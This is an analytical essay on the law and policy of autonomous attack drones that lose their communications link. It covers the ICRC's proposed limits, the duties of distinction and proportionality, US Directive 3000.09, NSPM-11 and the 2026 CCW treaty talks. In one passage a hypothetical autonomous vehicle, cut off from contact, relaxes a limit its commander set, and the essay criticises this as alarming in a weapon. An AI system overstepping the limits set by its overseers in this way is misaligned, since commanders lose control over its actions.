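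*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, the ability to change the goals later and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. When a drone loses its link, the commander can no longer change its goal, and the drone runs the loop on its own. The paper adds that control exists at several levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A commander who has lost contact with one drone can still decide not to launch the next, but can't protect people near the first.

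### Controls that work without a link

A commander can restrict a weapon to targets that stay military wherever they are, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Lawyers call these "military objectives by nature". Other things become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The hotel becomes civilian again when the troops leave, and a drone that took off before they left may have no way to detect the change.

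This restriction prevents attacks on things that have stopped being military. But it greatly limits the weapon's military usefulness, because armies also move soldiers in ordinary trucks, and an enemy who knew about the restriction would have a reason to use more of them. It also fails whenever the classifier labels something else as a tank.

Limits on area and duration work together to reduce the risk of attacking civilians. Suppose that civilian vehicles the software would mistake for targets enter each square kilometre of a district once every two hours on average. A drone that searches 4 km² for half an hour will encounter an average of one such vehicle. If it searches 1 km² for six minutes, the average falls to 0.05. The drone will also find far fewer real targets, and it cannot attack an enemy just outside the boundary. Like any geofence, the area limit fails if the drone misjudges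 its own position. The time limit is more reliable, but even a short one may not protect civilians, because a quiet village can fill with people in five minutes.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage when the software keeps making the same mistake, though it doesn't make any single attack safer. One-way drones with the same model share its mistakes, so the limit has to cover the whole operation. Drones without a link can't keep a joint count, so the simplest answer is to launch no more of them than the number of attacks allowed. The ICRC cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent. The convention exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban, provided that each submunition is designed to engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. A cap of ten would prevent an army facing 50 tanks from attacking most of them with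 these drones in one operation.

An order to attack can also have an expiry time. An operator's approval of an attack on a moving truck goes out of date within seconds or minutes, so if the drone hasn't struck within, say, 60 seconds of the last human confirmation, it must break off. Suppose a civilian vehicle stops dangerously close to the target once every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one does so is about 3% within 20 seconds of the last confirmation, 10% within 60 seconds and 63% within ten minutes.

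An expiry time limits how far a drone can fly after a person last confirms the order. At 25 m/s, a drone covers 1.5 km in 60 seconds, so a strike far behind the front would need a link that lasts into the final minute. The rule fails if anything other than a person can restart the clock. If the software counts its own lock on the target as confirmation, the order will not expire while the lock holds.

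The strictest default is for the drone to abort or disarm its warhead whenever it loses its link. This prevents any attack that a person can no longer stop, but it also lets the enemy stop attacks by jamming the link. If jamming breaks the link on 60% of flights, an army that aborts all of those flights needs 2.5 times as many drones to make the same number of attacks. Armies buy target lock largely to avoid losing attacks to jamming.

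The ICRC's looser standard would require a weapon that its user can't monitor and deactivate in time to have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, plus a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. In 1907, states similarly agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless if the user lost control of them. These mechanisms can fail. If one in 100 fails, 10,000 drones leave behind 100 live warheads. A backup with the same failure rate would reduce that to one if it failed independently, but the two may well fail together if they share a battery.

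A middle course lets the drone finish an attack that a person ordered but forbids it to choose a new target. The US Department of Defense set such a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms in the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09. These weapons had to be designed so that, after losing communications, they could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The directive's 2023 replacement doesn't repeat that wording in its policy section.

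Banning a drone from choosing a new target after it loses the original prevents target lock from turning into a search. The drawback for an army is that a drone that loses track of a truck must ignore a tank parked next to where the truck had been. The ban is also hard to enforce when the software mistakenly switches to a similar truck, because it will log the new truck as the original target.

### The duties of the person who launches

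International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs how armies fight, puts its duties on people. Three of those duties matter most for a weapon without a link:

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
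- Precaution: do everything feasible to spare civilians. This includes verifying the target, choosing suitable weapons and methods, and cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

These duties depend on someone judging a particular attack, so it matters when the attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because that is the last moment anyone can judge it. On this view, the commander must be satisfied before launch that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC's reading makes more sense, even for someone who wants armies to have these weapons,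 because if an attack began only when the sensors found a match, the legal duties would arise when no human could carry them out.

Proportionality is especially hard to judge in advance. The commander has to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power, and weigh it against a military advantage that changes during the battle. Several states, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole instead of strike by strike. The ICRC accepts a version of this for munitions that hunt radars as part of a larger assault on an enemy's air defences, but not for a weapon that attacks unrelated targets as they appear. Assessing unrelated strikes together would let a commander excuse a disproportionate one by averaging it with proportionate ones.

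### A bus stops beside the truck

Suppose an operator marks an army truck at the side of a road, and the drone loses its link to the operator with 40 seconds of flight left. Ten seconds later, a bus pulls in beside the truck and passengers start to get off. The target lock works as designed, and the drone hits the truck and kills a dozen passengers.

The operator respected distinction by aiming the attack at the truck, a military objective. The duties apply to attacks with any weapon, including this drone, which isn't an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition because a person chose the truck.

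Proportionality depends on what the operator could expect when ordering the attack. If the bus had already been there, killing a dozen passengers to destroy one truck would very probably have been excessive, though the law sets no numerical threshold. If the truck had parked at a bus stop at eight in the morning, the operator should have expected a bus. If it had parked on a track through an evacuated area, the operator would have had no reason to expect one and might have done nothing unlawful.

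The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply. The duty arises if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, but it falls on people, and none of them knows about the bus, even though the drone's camera may have recorded it. On a narrow reading, the duty has no effect once the link drops, and an army could avoid it by buying weapons that nobody can call back.

The ICRC largely rules out this excuse by considering the choice of weapon. It argues that using an autonomous weapon can't justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon, and that the rules may require the user to pick one that a person can stop. By the same reasoning, a unit with a fibre-optic drone ready to fly would struggle to defend choosing a drone that was likely to lose its link. A unit whose only alternative was artillery would have a better defence, because a shell can't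 be recalled after it is fired either.

Several of the controls would not have saved the passengers.

| Control | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|
| Only military objectives by nature | None, if an army truck counts as one |
| Area limit | Stops it if the planner excluded roads with bus stops |
| Limit of one attack | None |
| Order expires after 30 seconds | Stops it |
| Order expires after 60 seconds | None, because the drone arrives after 40 |
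| Abort when the link drops | Stops it |
| No new targets | None, because the drone kept to the old one |

Rules about target selection can't help when the target stays the same but its surroundings change. A monitor that recognised buses might stop the attack. A penalty for bystanders in the drone's scoring formula might also stop it, if the software detected them. The ICRC doesn't accept that such technical features fulfil the duty of precaution by themselves.

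If the operator approves only a type of truck rather than a specific truck, the commander has to consider, before launch, every truck the software might choose and every bus that might stop beside one.

### How much to forbid

The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon whose effects its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to blind firing, and thinks the ban would probably cover some swarms and weapons whose software keeps learning after activation. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, where no civilians are present, and within limits on area, duration and number of attacks. A person would have to supervise them where feasible.

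The case for these rules rests on the commander's duty to judge every possible strike in advance. A commander can do that only if there are few possibilities, and people's behaviour creates too many. Sensors are poor at recognising surrender, and states don't agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. If an army used large numbers of weapons that couldn't recognise surrender or wounds, the weapons might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that no one will be left alive.

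An army resisting an invasion could object that the ban on targeting people goes too far. It could argue that in a strip of land with no civilians left, drones that hunt infantry endanger only soldiers, and that it already shells the same strip with artillery that can't recognise surrender. The objection is serious, but a shell doesn't seek out survivors of the last one, so a drone that does is more dangerous to the wounded.

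The ICRC also wants states to act early. States banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them, but they banned anti-personnel mines only after long use, and some military powers won't give mines up before their rivals do. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans. That month the ICRC also objected that the draft before the CCW expert group had no ban on targeting people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. It gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

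Other governments think that commanders can exercise enough control before launch. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the group's references to control and judgment don't create standards beyond existing law or require constant direct control at every phase. American policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a rule.

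The best support for this view comes from older weapons. Armies have always fired weapons they couldn't call back, and the law judges whoever fired them by what that person knew and could expect. A commander with maps, lawyers and a day to plan may also judge better than an exhausted operator with four seconds of broken video. Wood and Rebera, who would rely heavily on the judgment of those who deploy these systems, warn that a person in or on the loop may not understand what is happening or be able to intervene in time.

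But a gunner chooses where the shell will land, while the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or where or when. Judgment before launch therefore gives the user a lot of control over a two-minute attack on warships in open water, but much less over a two-hour search along a main road. Accepting this comes close to accepting limits on area and time, though it doesn't settle whether a treaty should make them binding.

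A bolder claim is that autonomy could reduce civilian harm. Frightened soldiers may shoot early because waiting could kill them. An army can program a drone to wait for a clearer view and can accept losing it if the enemy shoots it down. Where jamming has made piloted drones useless, the realistic alternative to an autonomous drone may be to shell the whole street. An autonomous drone that finds and hits one truck would then be more humane.

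Much of that benefit comes from precision and from having nobody aboard. A drone with target lock offers both without letting software choose the target. There is still no good comparison of how often people and software attack the wrong target. Autonomy could also lead to more attacks by making them easier. If it halved the civilian deaths per attack but tripled the number of attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

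### From human control to human command

Campaigners and diplomats have argued for years about "meaningful human control" without agreeing on a definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take four common elements from earlier work:

- Operators have enough training and information to make informed decisions.
- They have a way to intervene, and enough time to use it.
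- Designers have tested the system thoroughly, so that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- An accountability framework covers the system from design to disposal.

A drone without a link could meet every condition except the one about intervening, which is probably what most people understand by "control".

The December 2025 draft from the CCW expert group (GGE on LAWS) uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without such judgement and control. "Context-appropriate" sensibly allows different rules for a ship's gun at sea and a drone over a town, but it also lets an army argue that no human intervention is required where jamming makes it impossible.

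Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with command. They argue that direct control wastes a machine's speed and fails when an enemy attacks the link. Their proposal builds on mission command, which goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army. Under mission command, a commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who took inspiration from the directives that patients write about their future medical care. The comparison suits a weapon without a link quite well, because patients also give instructions for a time when nobody can ask them.

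Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a communications dead zone, so it takes the detour before getting a reply. The commander approves once the message gets through.

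They present this as a success, which it probably is for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. The vehicle gained freedom because it had lost contact, and its software relaxed a limit to serve the wider purpose. A munition built the same way might keep searching after its 20 minutes were up, which would break the Department of Defense's rule that a weapon must stop or request operator input when it can't keep to its limits.

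Mission command among soldiers also rests on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept doesn't apply to machines. Officers who exceed an order know they may have to explain why to a court martial. Command could still be a workable standard for armed drones if the software could choose only the means, such as the route, and never relax the limits on target, area and time, which commanders would at least have to write down.

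### Who answers for an unforeseen strike

Wood and Rebera cite a debate about "responsibility gaps" that goes back to at least 2004. The bus case illustrates the worry, because the commander didn't intend or foresee the deaths, the developer didn't order the attack, and punishing a drone makes no sense. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts the erosion of accountability among the main risks of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, told delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

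Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap in responsibility, because people make a series of decisions before anyone deploys a weapon. The ICRC likewise holds that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. American policy requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to exercise appropriate care. These positions identify the people involved, but they don't establish that any of them did something wrong.

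When an autonomous drone kills civilians, someone is often to blame. A commander who sends a drone to search a town on market day should expect crowds, and is to blame if it kills people there. If the developer knew that its software ignored buses and hid this from the army, much of the blame shifts to the developer. However, the law of war crimes fits soldiers and their superiors better than it fits engineers.

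Responsibility is hard to assign when everybody was careful. Suppose the testers ran hundreds of trials and the commander checked the timetable, but an unscheduled bus arrived and the weapon hit it. A war-crimes conviction generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, and nobody had either. A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law even when no individual is guilty, and it may owe compensation. But if nobody could have expected the bus, there may have been no violation, and the state may not owe the victims' families anything.

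Human error can leave the same gap, as in the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado, which had no single cause. Autonomy can widen the gap because it spreads the decision among more people, and opaque software lets each of them claim that they couldn't have known. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would narrow the gap when software behaves unexpectedly. If commanders may launch only weapons whose effects they can predict, a commander who says that nobody could have predicted the effects is admitting fault. The ban would do less about unexpected events on the road, such as the unscheduled bus.

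Before launch, an army can partly settle who is responsible for a strike by having one named officer sign for the target type, the area and the expiry time, and by keeping that record off the drone. If the drone kills passengers and there is no such record, their families may never learn whether the commander ignored a transport timetable or the software failed in a way nobody had seen before.

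## National policies and treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, but individual countries set the rules on who may build them and who must approve them. The best-known rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023.

The Directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires extra approval within the Pentagon for some weapons. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the quoted phrase without clarifying it. The vague wording lets the department that wants a weapon decide how much human judgment is appropriate for it.

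### Two approvals inside the Pentagon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development, when engineers turn the preliminary design into the real product, and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

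The first review mostly covers plans. Under the Department of Defense's text, the three officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

By the second review, the developers must have tested the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that they can reprogram it quickly. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, someone must be ready to monitor changes in its surroundings and data, and the legal review must be complete. A working group of officials from the department's policy, testing, legal and AI offices advises the reviewers, who also work for the department.

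Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

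The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits the second exemption. Semi-autonomous weapons include homing munitions that lock on after launch, provided that the crew uses tactics that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the chosen target. Such a munition can therefore fly beyond human control, switch on its seeker and attack without the three officials having reviewed it.

Some weapons fall outside the Directive, including mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example over a wire. A fibre-optic attack drone that a pilot flies all the way to its target probably belongs in this last group. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the Directive binds only the Defense Department. It doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces.

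The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version of the Directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version dropped that exception from the waiver clause, but another part still requires the armed services to have lawyers review their weapons.

The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's 2012 policy lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits, according to advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense. It added a working group, a flowchart, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 text limited attacks only to the time the commander intended. The revision also limits them to the intended area and adds other constraints, an improvement that matters for weapons without a communications link.

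### What changed in Washington in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the Directive. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of Washington Post reporting, reported that officials were still revising the Directive after the September treaty talks. There has been no public sign of a new version since.

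The order leaves the content of the update fairly open. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep the phrase about human judgment. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the published Directive may not contain all the rules.

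Doctrine could matter as much as the Directive itself, because reviewers judge a weapon partly by the doctrine and training for its use. Bloomberg has reported that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April. Such a change can alter how much judgment operators exercise in practice, even if the Directive stays the same.

NSPM-11 also deals with companies that supply AI. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, arguing that elected governments and their commanders, not a supplier, should decide what the military may lawfully do.

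The memorandum largely supports the Pentagon's position. Agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the contract rule as a duty to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and notes that many see it as a response to the Anthropic case. The text is a little narrower, since it clearly covers switching off a system in service but less clearly covers refusing at the outset to sell a model for a particular purpose.

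Part of the rule makes sense even to someone who shares Anthropic's worries. If a supplier could change a weapon's model without telling the army, the army's test results would no longer describe the weapon it was using. But the rule also removes an outside check on the department, and the Directive doesn't provide one. The dispute matters less for the small drones now in use than one would expect from the publicity, because models of Anthropic's size don't fit on them. It matters more for planning software that chooses targets before launch.

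On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). It would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services. In a one-page plan dated 30 November, Pentagon planners aim to send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

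Creating a new combatant command requires legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the planners wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command, as it does to the whole department. However, the Directive names the bodies that design weapons, test them and submit them for review, such as the armed services and Special Operations Command. The new command isn't among them, so the overdue update would need to settle who submits its weapons for review. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, which will strain a review process that requires three senior officials to read each case.

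### Other governments' stated policies

In a 2018 paper for the treaty talks, China objected to weapons with five features: they would be lethal, work without human control for the whole of their task, be impossible to stop once started, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by themselves in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. China could support a ban on these terms and still build every weapon in use over Ukraine. A drone that has lost its link to its operator, for example, might have the first three features, but the description would not cover it if its software recognised particular targets and its model did not change during use.

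The definition in Russia's 2019 paper was narrow in another way, covering only fully autonomous uncrewed systems "other than ordnance". A one-way attack drone is arguably ordnance, so the definition may exclude the weapons that Russia fires in the largest numbers.

Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. The life cycle includes design, testing and the decision to launch, so the policy's requirement can be met even if no one is involved when the weapon strikes. Losing the communications link between a weapon and its operator therefore doesn't automatically breach the policy.

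Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing negotiations on binding rules. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), all three argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Ukraine's defence ministry has described particular weapons, such as an interceptor whose operator still makes the whole decision to use force. These descriptions cover current practice and don't commit Ukraine to keeping it.

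### How consensus shapes the treaty talks

The CCW, the 1980 convention that hosts the talks, is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop the others from adopting a new protocol in this forum, even though the protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

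The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). It did produce a protocol in 2003, but that covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

One advantage of consensus is that rules accepted by the United States, Russia and China would cover many of the armies that build these weapons. But the need for consensus also limits what a text can include. To agree on elements for a possible instrument in September 2026, the expert group removed parts of the text and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

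According to Adevărul, American and Russian diplomats pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day. Three provisions disappeared:

- a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably;
- a reference to ethical considerations;
- a rule that a person must check military targets identified by AI before an attack.

The UN's cameras were off, and officials had asked campaign groups to leave the room. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly double the number in many other delegations, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. One participant said a series of small amendments gradually weakened the text. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not comment to the Post, so its account comes mainly from people who disliked the result.

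Some of the deletions matter more than others. Tests and the duty to judge an attack in advance already require some predictability, although an explicit clause would have made that requirement harder to dispute. The rule about checking targets would have added more, because existing law requires people to do everything feasible to verify a target but doesn't explicitly require a person to look at each one.

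### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's text went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons, restrict others and keep humans responsible for the use of force. They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year. About 100 states supported binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

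Procedural disputes disrupted the conference before it reached the subject. Al Bayan reports that Russia objected to the agenda and wanted to confine speeches by the European Union and other observers to one session at the end of the week. The president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoeni, suspended the opening meeting soon after it began, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of further procedural objections.

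On the last night of the talks, diplomats argued for hours over a few words. Russia would not accept "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Early on 21 November, the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The expert group will draft the text and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

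The choice of verb matters because "negotiate" normally suggests a treaty, while states can "elaborate" a declaration that binds nobody. The words "by consensus" matter at least as much, because an opponent can now block the text itself and, if states agree on the text, the decision to make it binding.

Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but the final-night refusal he describes came from Russia. Responsibility is hard to assign under consensus because, once Russia had refused, the United States and Israel didn't need to show whether they would have blocked the proposal on their own.

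Reactions to the result depended mostly on what people had thought possible. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called the result an "empty agreement", according to Løvold. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

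Tegmark's phrase is too strong, since the earlier talks had no mandate to produce any instrument. But the current mandate doesn't rule out any weapon in advance, and armies can still buy and use these weapons during its two years.

### Arguments over a binding treaty

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to a drone without a link, so opponents of a treaty are partly right that existing law is enough. But governments disagree about what those duties require, including when an attack by such a drone begins, and a treaty could settle that. Existing law also does not specify whether an army may rely on a weapon that nobody can call back. The opponents' claim is also convenient for states that want to keep developing these weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the United States and Russia want fewer restrictions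 on developing them.

The Trump administration argues that AI can protect civilians by making attacks more precise, and that rivals are developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The second point is harder for treaty supporters to answer, because compliance is hard to check when outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or software picked a target.

Supporters reply that a treaty can still influence buyers, engineers and allies, even when inspectors can't see inside a drone. They also worry that the weapons will spread. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain them. A ban wouldn't stop a criminal gang from adapting a commercial drone, though it could reduce the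 supply of finished weapons.

Outside the convention, one state can't block a vote. In the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, 163 of the UN's 193 members (84%) backed a resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations. The ICRC urged governments to find a way to act on that call. The same committee approved its first resolution on these weapons in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5, but that one asked only for a report. The request has become much stronger without losing many votes. However, Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so voting for one commits a government to little.

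Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to leave the CCW's consensus-based framework. Governments that had grown tired of the CCW have already negotiated two treaties outside it, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

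A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be stricter and quicker to negotiate, but the same large military powers would probably not join. It might still be worthwhile because it would bind many countries that could otherwise buy such weapons, and might make it awkward for its members to fight alongside armies that use them. But it would not directly protect people from Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia. States could also prepare a separate treaty while the expert group continues its work. This would give opponents in Geneva a reason to compromise, although it might equally give them an excuse to stop trying.

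### Which rules reach a weapon without a link

Most of these rules apply before launch. Suppose again that an operator marks a truck and the link fails. The drone may finish that attack, or its designers may have set it to look for another truck if it loses the first.

| Rule | Status | Finishing the attack on the marked truck | Looking for another truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 version | No longer in force | Exempt from senior review | Needs senior approval, and designers of exempt drones must prevent it |
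| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | In force, with an update overdue | Exempt from senior review | Needs senior approval or a waiver |
| Human check of targets identified by AI | Dropped in September 2026 | Probably allowed, because a person chose the truck | Probably forbidden |
| ICRC proposals | Under discussion | Not covered | Allowed only within limits on targets, area and time, and with a way to deactivate the drone |
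| Review Conference mandate | Agreed in November 2026 | No rule yet | No rule yet |

The third row is uncertain because the Romanian summary doesn't give the deleted clause's wording. If the clause applied only to software that advises staff officers, it might not have covered the drone.

Two American texts could be read more strictly than the table suggests. One of the ethical principles in the 2023 Directive calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. NSPM-11 calls for AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Under a literal reading, no weapon beyond radio range meets that definition during its flight. The Pentagon is unlikely to read it that way, because that reading would rule out many ordinary homing missiles if their software counted as AI. A designer could also argue that a timer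 or an onboard monitor provides the correction, although a timer can only end an attack that runs too long and can't detect that the drone is attacking the wrong truck.

Dropping the 2012 clause on lost communications also changed the Directive less than it might seem. A drone designed to search after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so senior officials still have to review it. But the old clause dealt with accidents better because it applied whatever mode the designers intended. It would cover a target lock that drifts from the marked truck to a similar one. The 2023 exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, so it doesn't account for unintended drift. The Pentagon could restore the old clause in the update it already has to give the president, without waiting for the treaty talks in Geneva.
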